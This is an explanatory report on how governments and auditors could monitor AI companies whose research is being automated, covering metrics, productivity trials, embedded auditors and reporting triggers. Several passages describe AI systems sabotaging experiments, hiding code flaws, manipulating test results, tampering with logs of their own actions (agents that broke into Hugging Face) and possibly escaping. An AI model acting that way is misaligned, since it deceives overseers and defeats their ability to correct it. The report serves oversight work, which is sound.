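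Subversion incidents are actual attempts by AI systems to undermine research, such as sabotaging an experiment, hiding a flaw in code or manipulating a test result. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to record how serious each attempt was, how they detected it, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The last is hard to judge, and a company could reclassify embarrassing cases as mistakes.

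A low count can also result from poor monitoring, so the figure is more useful alongside the test in which the company plants acts of sabotage to see how many it catches. Suppose the monitoring catches 40 of 50 planted attempts and finds 12 real ones in the same quarter. There were about 15 real attempts if they are as easy to catch as planted ones, and more if AI systems hide them better. A full description of an incident could teach others how to evade the monitoring, so governments should receive the details in confidence.

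### Where the compute and the money go

As companies automate research, they will probably use a larger share of their compute to run AI systems internally. Reporting how they divide compute among training, experiments, internal AI use and customers would show this shift. Comparing internal use with customer use helps separate automation from ordinary growth, because a growing company needs more compute for both.

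The comparison can still mislead. If customers left, the internal share would rise without any change in research. If models became cheaper to run, agents could do more research on the same share of compute. The categories also overlap, because an agent running an experiment uses compute for both its reasoning and the experiment. A company that wanted to appear less automated could count all of that compute as experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate these figures as highly sensitive because competitors could learn from them how much compute a company has and how productively it is used. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing even the compute used for their main training runs.

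The capital share is simpler to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Total spending includes salaries, compute and other costs. If AI systems take over people's work, money should move from salaries to compute, and compute's share of the total should rise. But that share also rises when a company trains a larger model, pays more for chips or wastes compute. The share reveals less than a detailed breakdown, so companies could feasibly report it to a government in confidence, and industry totals could be published.

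### An invented company over four quarters

The figures in this table are invented. They show how one company's metrics might change over a year, with costs in millions of dollars.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Compute for large training runs | 300 | 750 | 300 | 300 |
| Compute for experiments | 200 | 200 | 250 | 250 |
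| Compute for running AI researchers | 50 | 50 | 200 | 450 |
| Other costs | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| **Capital share** | 69% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| **AI researchers' share of research compute** | 9% | 5% | 27% | 45% |
| **Major decisions that followed an AI recommendation** | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| **Defects found during review, per 1,000 AI-written changes** | 60 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
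| **Defects found later, per 1,000 changes** | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| **Detected subversion attempts** | 4 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| **Compute needed for a fixed test score (quarter 1 = 100)** | 100 | 84 | 71 | 50 |

The capital share is 80 per cent in both the second and fourth quarters, and total spending is the same. But in the second quarter the company was paying for a big training run, and AI systems doing research used only 5 per cent of its research compute. By the fourth quarter they used 45 per cent. A regulator who saw only the capital share would have raised the alarm in the second quarter, when the research hadn't changed, and relaxed in the third, when automation increased sharply. Payroll didn't change all year, so tracking staff numbers wouldn't have helped either.

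The total number of defects also stayed constant, at 70 per 1,000 changes, but reviewers missed 14 per cent of them in the first quarter and 57 per cent in the fourth. The true fourth-quarter figure is probably higher, because people have had less time to find defects in recent work. Over the same period, the share of major decisions that followed an AI recommendation rose from 10 to 55 per cent. Either trend would be less worrying alone, but together they are a reason to slow down until someone finds out why reviewers are missing more defects.

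Subversion attempts rose from 4 to 18, but the company spent nine times as much on running AI researchers, so attempts per dollar fell by half. The individual agents may have become better behaved or better at hiding their attempts. Either way, people had more than four times as many incidents to deal with.

Compute efficiency doubled about once a year through the third quarter, then grew about twice as fast in the fourth. This could be the first effect of automation on the pace of progress. But a single good idea from a human researcher could also have caused the speedup, and one quarter is too short to tell which.

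Automation clearly increased in the third quarter, and progress sped up in the fourth. If the company reported a month after each quarter ended, officials would learn of the increase after progress had already sped up, so the reports would give little early warning. Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics measure automation only after it has happened.

They also warn that a small change in the metrics can hide a large change in speed. Suppose AI systems do 90 per cent of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research can then go at most ten times as fast as before. If AI systems take over half of the remaining work, automation rises only from 90 to 95 per cent, but the maximum speed doubles.

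### METR's trials and the limits of staff surveys

A company could avoid much of this accounting by asking its researchers how much faster AI makes them, but METR's first trial with software developers gives a strong reason for caution. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers were recruited to complete 246 real tasks in large software projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI.

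The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that it would reduce their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still believed that it had saved them 20 per cent. Outside experts in both economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The developers used early-2025 tools, mainly a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other work or later models. The developers' own estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, which matters more for monitoring because a staff survey records only what people believe.

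A follow-up that began in August 2025 did not establish how much AI had improved since the original study. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less, but both results were compatible with AI making people slightly slower. In a February post, METR (2026) called the data unreliable because those who gained most from AI were avoiding the experiment. Some developers refused to do half their work without it, even for pay, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

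METR therefore thinks the real gains were probably larger than the measured ones. Such experiments are the best way to check people's impressions, but they become harder to run as AI becomes more useful. An AI company would have even more trouble running one, because few of its researchers still work without AI and it would lose valuable time by making them try.

Surveys can be more useful if they ask separately about speed and the value of the work. METR (2026) did this in a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. The numbers can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, even though the project has little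 need for it.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and put the question to managers or productivity specialists instead of the researchers.

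Counting output avoids self-deception but requires an assumption about quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher achieves, provided each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI-written code can be longer without doing more.

### What the September 2026 paper asks companies to report

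The September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions builds on the fourteen metrics, and two of its authors, Alan Chan and Hilary Greaves, also worked on the March proposal. Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to send standardised reports to governments and independent auditors for three purposes, including detecting the start of an intelligence explosion and showing whether people remain in control. For the first, companies would report what fraction of research contributions AI systems produce and how fast algorithms improve. For the second, they would report incidents and explain how they oversee their internal systems.

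The fourteen metrics help less with the remaining purpose, which is to estimate how likely an explosion is. Companies would have to report how much shortages of compute and data, long training runs, and hard-to-automate tasks slow their research. They would also have to provide the data needed to estimate r, the returns to research effort, including how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do researchers' work.

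The invented company shows why a two-way split between staff and compute isn't enough. In the fourth quarter, leaving out large training runs and other costs, it spent $200 million on staff, $250 million on experiments and $450 million on running AI researchers. AI researchers are a form of labour, so labour accounted for $650 million of the $900 million total, or 72 per cent. An outsider who could see only staff and compute would count just the $200 million spent on staff and put labour's share at 22 per cent.

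The simple correction for a fixed supply of chips multiplies r by labour's share of spending. Starting from the 1.39 in the growth calculation:

staff alone: 1.39 × 0.22 ≈ 0.31

staff and AI researchers: 1.39 × 0.72 ≈ 1.00

r is far below the threshold for an explosion if we count only staff, but right at it if we also count AI researchers. The correction is crude, and shares of spending will change as AI labour becomes cheaper, but refining the method could not make up for the missing number.

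Cunningham and colleagues ask for a similar breakdown, with data as a fourth category. They also want to know how fast algorithms improve inside companies and what share of technical advances AI produces. They believe companies could share these measures publicly, whereas Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider detailed compute figures too sensitive to publish. The two positions are easier to reconcile if companies publish only rough percentages, perhaps after a delay. To estimate r, researchers need spending shares over several years, but not last month's figures.

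### Why more data may not settle the argument

In July 2025, CSET invited researchers, officials and company staff to a closed workshop on automated AI research. Participants included people on both sides of the debate about how fast AI will change the world, such as Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and justifies some preparation, but disagreed about how likely it is.

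They also agreed that better indicators would be valuable. But the workshop's report, published in January 2026, warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because each side can explain away unwelcome evidence. When AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress blamed a basic lack of intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools. When AI takes over more research tasks, one side expects this to speed up the automation of the rest. The other replies that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so the rest will take much longer.

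Some indicators could still distinguish between the two views. If researchers kept finding new kinds of work that AI could not do, people would probably remain central even while progress was fast, but full automation would be more plausible if the list of such tasks kept shrinking. It would help if both sides said beforehand which results would change their minds.

The workshop's report marks only three indicators as both especially valuable and especially easy to collect: the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measurements of research progress such as compute efficiency, and the impressions of researchers inside companies. However, METR's tasks are now too short for the best models, and researchers can misjudge how much AI helps them. The report marks the division of research spending as neither, although later work on r depends on it.

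CSET also lists the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one, which is not among the fourteen metrics. A company could easily report this gap in months. A widening gap would suggest that the company was keeping the AI systems that are best at research for its own use. Outsiders would also learn less and less about the current state of AI from tests of public models.

### Publication, totals and confidential reports

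Publishing the metrics lets independent researchers check calculations and find explanations that officials miss, but it also encourages companies to choose flattering measures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for four of the more sensitive metrics: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute and the capital share. With confidential reporting, the public would have to trust an agency to understand the figures and act on them.

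Industry-wide totals are a possible compromise, but they work badly when only a few companies matter. Suppose AI researchers use 10 per cent of research compute at two companies and 70 per cent at a third of the same size. The average is 30 per cent, which would hide the one company where an intelligence explosion might be starting. Totals also protect secrets poorly in a small group, because each company can subtract its own numbers to get the combined figure for its rivals. If there were only two companies, each would learn the other's exact figure. Totals are therefore better for informing the public about a trend than for giving a government early warning.

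CSET suggests that companies give detailed information to the government and more general reports to everyone else. The American government could set this up through voluntary partnerships with CAISI, its centre for testing AI, or require it under existing powers such as the Defense Production Act. Workshop participants disagreed about how much should be compulsory. Some with government experience said that companies already shared information willingly in private. A strict legal duty might put lawyers in charge of what a company says, and the required figures might become outdated before the law changed.

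These are good reasons to keep a compulsory list short but weaker reasons to have none, because companies can stop reporting voluntarily just when they have something to hide. Spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers would suit a compulsory list, since companies track these costs anyway and the categories should remain meaningful as models change. Measures of defects or subversion still need to be tested with different definitions, which is easier under informal cooperation.

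If companies had to use the same definitions in reports to investors and regulators, it would be harder for them to exaggerate automation to one and understate it to the other. A company could still record its agents' compute as ordinary experiments in every report, and nobody could detect this from the totals alone.

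## Auditors working inside AI companies

If a company records its agents' compute as ordinary experiments, someone can discover this only by checking its reports against its logs and machines and questioning its staff. Embedded auditors would have access to the logs, machines and staff all the time instead of for a few days a year.

### What a periodic report leaves out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information cannot replace outside inspection, because many important details are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. It also points to the poor record of industries in which companies check their own work. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, has founded an institute called AVERI to promote independent audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent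 safety audits*, 2026).

Auditors can be right about everything they examine and still misjudge a company. They might check a public chatbot without seeing a riskier internal version, or miss a tool that engineers connect to a model after the test. Two programs that are safe separately may do harm when one acts on the other's output. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its research code exposed. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

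An auditor inside the company also learns things that nobody would put in a report. Suppose the company states that a person reviewed every major training decision last quarter. An auditor who sat in on the meetings would know whether the reviewer had two days to study each proposal or ten minutes. The auditor could also find out who wrote the statement and whether that person had a reason to make it sound reassuring.

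### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Two American agencies already keep staff inside the organisations they regulate, and Chan and colleagues cite both as examples to follow for AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power site. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid the operator from warning staff that an inspector is coming. The inspectors report to the NRC, which can fine the operator or order it to shut the reactor down.

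*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* compares banking with AI. It reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, tends to place examiners permanently in the offices of the largest. Financial supervisors can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. They can also require employees to discuss business only on company email and phones, so that there is a record. Large banks send supervisors some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. Supervisors spend most of their time reading these figures, but they also investigate particular subjects in depth and meet managers regularly. The essay gives staffing figures only for another bank supervisor, the Federal Reserve, which in 2014 had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank groups.

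Both agencies have missed serious problems while their staff were on site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed them on.

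The OCC's best-known failure concerns Wells Fargo, where employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The agency's own 2017 review found that its examiners knew in 2010 of about 700 internal complaints about sales practices but did not follow them up properly. More access would not have helped in either case, because the inspectors already had the evidence. An auditor at an AI company could similarly fail to follow up on a slow rise in the number of defects that reviewers miss.

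The 2008 financial crisis also showed that supervisors who concentrated on one bank at a time had neglected the danger that banks posed to each other. Supervisors have since made more use of stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with trouble elsewhere, and of "horizontal" examinations, which study the same question at several banks at once. A horizontal examination of AI companies could show whether research at one company was speeding up much more than at the others. An auditor who knew only that company might mistake the speedup for normal progress.

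### Where the comparison breaks down

AI suits this kind of supervision in one respect, because there are few companies to supervise. According to the essay, there are eight bank groups under the Federal Reserve's most comprehensive supervision and 54 American nuclear power plants, but only three to six American companies at the frontier of AI.

Inspectors would have a harder task at AI companies than at nuclear plants or banks. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, and banks calculate how much they could lose on a bad day, but there is no agreed measure of an AI model's safety. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 revision of their guidance on the risks of mathematical models because they considered the technology too new and changeable.

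A nuclear reactor does much the same thing every day, so an inspector can learn what is normal and look for departures from it. An AI laboratory keeps changing its product, sometimes before an auditor has finished examining the first version. Unlike a reactor, an AI system can also try to hide what it has done. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions, so an auditor may have to doubt the company's records even when its staff are honest.

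Legal authority matters most. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency do not need an invitation, and their agencies can punish a company that refuses to cooperate. If an AI company refuses to cooperate with auditors it has invited, they can complain or leave.

Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, proposes public supervisors with a right to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it. They could block, delay or reverse a model's deployment, or order changes. Wills acknowledges that supervisors sometimes wield such power with little accountability, but thinks they often use it well. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, he presents supervision as a way to reduce risk without unduly stifling innovation.

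The argument for discretion is that fixed rules are easy to game. A company that knows which 14 figures a regulator will read can improve those and neglect everything else, but it can't prepare in the same way for a supervisor who may ask for anything. Continuous supervision can also catch dangers that arise during research, which a check before each public release would find too late. According to the essay on supervision, the staff needn't work in the company's offices all year. British bank supervisors mostly don't, and AI supervisors might need to be there only to examine a model's weights, which should not leave the building.

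### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit proves depends on what the auditors could see and how much they had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of a report can tell how much the audit proves.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
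| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs; compute records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and full compute accounts; authority to examine any decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
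| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

If a company had misrecorded its agents' compute as experiments, AAL-1 auditors would probably accept its written statement. AAL-2 auditors could check a sample of compute records and would find the error if it was common. AAL-3 auditors would have accounts for all the company's computing and could trace each large job to its purpose. AAL-4 auditors would also test whether someone had altered the accounts or the machines that produced them.

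Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments in the technology began soon. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

AAL-3 might also take longer than an intelligence explosion would allow, because auditors gain confidence partly by watching a company for years. In the growth calculation, auditors who started only once AI research was fully automated would have 17 months to learn how the company worked before progress became ten times as fast.

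Audit reports also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, examine training runs and incidents as they happen, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change daily. Each conclusion would state the conditions it depends on and expire when they change.

### Testing whether staff understand the research

Even with full access to a company's records, an auditor could not tell whether anyone there understands the work. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but certification only establishes that management processes exist. Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield propose "comprehension audits" to test whether staff understand the work. Outside experts would question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners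 question a doctoral student about a thesis.

The auditors first choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training method. They pick some at random and others because something looks wrong, for instance when a team's output has tripled while its reviewers have written fewer comments. They study the code, results and records without telling the team. Then they call a meeting at short notice, so that team members don't have time to learn what they should already know about the work.

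The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone can answer questions about each important part.

Bodkin and colleagues set three levels of understanding. The team must know in depth how it designed the work, why it made its main decisions and how the code behaves. It needs good familiarity with the findings and the analysis behind them. It does not have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already understands, since every AI company would fail a stricter test.

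In one of their invented examples, a program runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70 per cent of the code, and a reviewer approved every change. The team explains the overall design well, but when an auditor asks what happens if an experiment stops early, the team leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so an unfinished model could win. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

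After a failure, the company has to stop developing the contribution and pause the release, even internally, of every system that depends on it until the staff show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its right to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. If the gap in understanding is smaller, the team passes conditionally and gets a deadline for closing it.

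An engineer can pass the audit even if the research is poor. In another invented case, an engineer repeats a test after an odd result, reports the second result and cannot properly justify discarding the first. The engineer passes because the audit is designed to detect ignorance of the work, not poor scientific judgement. An auditor worried about a flawed safety test would have to examine the test separately.

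The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a share p of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the failure rate were 25 per cent, 17 audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If it were 5 per cent, 17 audits would find nothing 42 per cent of the time, and reaching a 99 per cent chance would take 90 audits. Random sampling can therefore reveal that a company no longer understands much of its research, but it could easily miss the one team that is training the next model without understanding it. To find that team, auditors would have to choose the most important work deliberately.

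No AI company had tried comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues published their proposal in October 2026. They suggest a three-month pilot in which two full-time auditors would examine at least 22 contributions. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting setting up access. One test of the pilot would be whether two auditors, grading separately, agreed at least 90 per cent of the time. If auditors could not agree on what counts as understanding, a company would have good reason to resist a halt based on their verdict.

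### Human review in open-source AI projects

AI companies don't publish figures on how well their staff understand AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues therefore looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a proposed change as AI-assisted if it carried a tool's signature, came from an agent's account or had a name that certain tools generate. By the second quarter of 2026, 17 per cent of proposed changes met at least one of these criteria. The true share must be higher, because many tools leave no trace.

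The median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Human reviewers wrote far fewer comments per line:

| Changes that projects accepted | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed by another person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
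| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The last two rows, derived from the study's monthly totals, make the decline look smaller. Comments per line fell by more than half, but comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Most of the drop in comments per line came from longer changes, and reviewers wrote as many comments on an AI-assisted change as on any other. Longer changes need more checking, though, so each line probably got less attention than before.

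These figures exclude 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, many of them probably made with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20 per cent in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout the period, the June figure was 44 per cent, so much of the apparent drop reflects a change in which projects the study covered. The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes is also uncertain, because it disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors.

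Comments are also an imperfect sign of understanding, since someone can read a change carefully without commenting, or read it carelessly and leave many comments about spelling. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would read closely. Open-source projects also differ from private research at a frontier company, where staff share an office and can discuss a change without writing a comment. The data justify looking inside the companies, but they can't show that people there have stopped understanding their own research.

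### What companies and governments have promised

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Bodkin and colleagues report that both companies promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also asked governments to require such access. Neither pledge includes testing whether staff understand the research.

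On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would break its promise to the president without breaking any law.

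Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in 2026, requires annual audits. These could catch a company that ignores its own safety rules, but a yearly audit is a poor way to notice an acceleration that might take only months.

Two California bills address who the auditors would be. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given companies a reason to accept an audit, but it would also have left injured people with less recourse if a certifier was too lenient. AB 1405, from the same year, would have set up a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. Fortune reports that some people read the EU's AI Act and its code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors.

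METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the best-documented example of inside access so far. The work began a month before Amodei's pledge. METR had roughly the time and access of an AAL-2 audit, but it was estimating the pace of research, not checking whether the company's safety claims were true. The public saw only a redacted report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies' boards, and in some cases regulators, the full audit report even when the public sees only part of it. They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

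### Capture, expertise, secrets and money

Auditors who spend years inside a company may come to share its point of view or hope to be hired by it. Regulators call this capture, and the essay on supervision concedes that close supervision makes it more likely than rules that leave little to judgement do. In 2019, the GAO reported that the OCC could do more to prevent capture in its supervision of large banks. Wills suggests moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before taking a job at a company they supervised, and having a second agency check their work. But with only three to six companies to rotate among, a supervisor would soon have worked with most of the industry. Rotation also loses some of the knowledge that makes embedding a supervisor worthwhile.

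Independence is harder still because few people are qualified, and many of them own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who leads an audit from owning shares in the company, but let former employees do narrow technical tasks on the team if they disclose their interests. Teams as large as the Federal Reserve's, at three to six companies, would employ only 45 to 120 people. But those people would have to understand research that even METR found hard to interpret, and the companies can pay them far more. For comparison, AVERI was trying to raise $13 million to support a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

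Each auditor adds a risk that someone will leak a secret or that a spy will steal a laptop. Companies already accept this risk with financial auditors and with potential buyers, who send small "clean teams" to examine confidential documents and keep team members out of competing business decisions. AI auditors could work on company premises, use computers that the company secures, and each see only part of the research. Software can also let auditors test a model without copying it, while preventing the company from seeing the test questions. Anthropic and Britain's AISI have tried one such system, though only on small models that were not in commercial use. These measures protect a model's weights better than they protect ideas, because an auditor who learns why one company's research has sped up will still know it when visiting a competitor.

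The cost is modest. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties of California's law, and a much smaller share of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The greater danger is that auditors who depend on a company for income or continued access will hesitate to criticise it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it still needed the company's permission to work there.

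Brundage and colleagues would forbid any payment that depends on the audit's result, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the company. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, like the one Congress created for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. Bank supervision is simpler, since banks pay fees to the regulator and have no say in who examines them. Under a similar proposal for AI from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), developers could choose some of their auditors from an accredited list, but the government would assign others and could order an extra examination if it had cause for concern.

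## What governments could do with an early warning

Auditors inside an AI company might notice research speeding up months before the public does. Whether a government could act in time depends on how often officials receive figures on the pace of research and which responses they have already prepared.

### How much a quarterly report would miss

The 17 months in the growth calculation contain nine doublings of software quality, each shorter than the last:

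| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in months | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Months since full automation | 4.5 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

The last four doublings take just over three months in total, so a company that reported quarterly could improve its software almost 16-fold between reports.

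Suppose the quarters start on the day of full automation and each report takes a month to compile. The report on the first 12 months would show research running at less than three times its starting speed. The next would show it at about five times that speed in month 15, but by the time officials read the report in month 16, the true figure would be more than six. The report after that would arrive in month 19, about two months after research had reached ten times its starting speed.

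If r were 1, every doubling would take 4.5 months and quarterly reports would be frequent enough. A government cannot know beforehand which case it faces, so it would do better to tie reports to progress than to the calendar. It could require a company to report each time its software efficiency doubled and each time it began using a more capable model for research. At today's pace, the efficiency rule would produce two or three reports a year. Near the end of the growth calculation, it would produce one every two or three weeks, so measurement would have to be automated.

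### Setting a trigger early enough

Officials who start debating what to do after a report arrives will lose more time. They could instead agree on a trigger, a measured level at which a particular response begins. In the growth calculation, once research runs at k times its starting pace, the time left until it reaches ten times that pace is roughly:

months left = 19 × (1/k − 1/10)

The 19 is the number of months until the growth equation breaks down. In the worst case, research passes the trigger just after a reporting period ends, so officials wait for another full period and then for the report. The table allows a month to compile a quarterly report and a week to compile a monthly one.

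| Pace that triggers a response | Months left at that moment | Left after a quarterly report | Left after a monthly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10.8 | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| 2 times | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 times | 4.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 times | 1.9 | None | 0.7 |

With quarterly reports, a trigger set at three times the starting pace could leave governments less than two weeks to act. A trigger set at twice the pace would leave more than three months, which is enough time to use an existing power but far too little to pass a law.

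It is also harder to tell when a low trigger has been reached. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a government with a trigger of 2 would have acted under some methods and not under others. It would have to choose the method and the baseline in advance. An eleven-week investigation like METR's would use up more than half of the remaining time if it began when research reached three times its starting pace.

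The 17 months start at full automation, and people still direct most of Anthropic's research, so METR's result does not mean that the period has begun. A trigger based on the share of research that AI systems carry out could therefore give an earlier warning than one based on speed. It would also cause more false alarms, since automation may rise without research speeding up much. Governments could respond to signs of automation with modest measures, such as monthly reports and briefings for ministers, and save restrictions on research for a measured rise in speed.

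### Measures a government could prepare

Chan and colleagues list measures that governments should consider preparing, but they do not say what level of any indicator should trigger them. One measure is to set conditions for continuing to develop or use a model. A company might have to show that it monitors its automated research well, consult a wider group of people, or limit how much its capabilities rise in a given period.

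The effect of such a limit depends heavily on the length of the period. Suppose a government allowed one doubling of software quality per quarter. In the growth calculation, this limit would take effect about eight months after full automation, and the nine doublings would take 29 months instead of 17. A limit of four doublings per year allows the same average rate, but it would not restrict the company at all in the first year, and the company could use up its second-year allowance in under five months. Either version also needs a measure of progress that companies cannot easily manipulate.

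Governments could also order data centres to pause specific jobs. They would agree beforehand with data-centre operators and AI companies on how to stop automated research without switching off services that hospitals or businesses rely on. The order would have to cover the research as a whole, because otherwise researchers could switch to other models, as those at OpenAI did in August. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies run some automated research on networks with no outside connection, so that AI systems cannot escape or send out copies of themselves.

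Some preparations would be useful even if nobody wanted to slow research down. Governments could write emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and a loss of control over AI systems, and rehearse them in war games. They could also learn to use AI safely in their own work, fund medical defences against AI-designed pathogens, and offer prizes or tax relief for safety research.

A strategy paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also favours preparing for several possible futures. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, it advises the United States to keep its options open, with "break-glass" plans for crises and technology for verifying possible agreements. RAND identifies five main uncertainties, including how soon AI's dangers will outweigh its benefits, whether people can cooperate to restrain it, and whether one country could gain a decisive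 advantage. Monitoring research would help mainly with timing. It would reveal little about whether rival states would cooperate, and that determines which of the prepared options would work.

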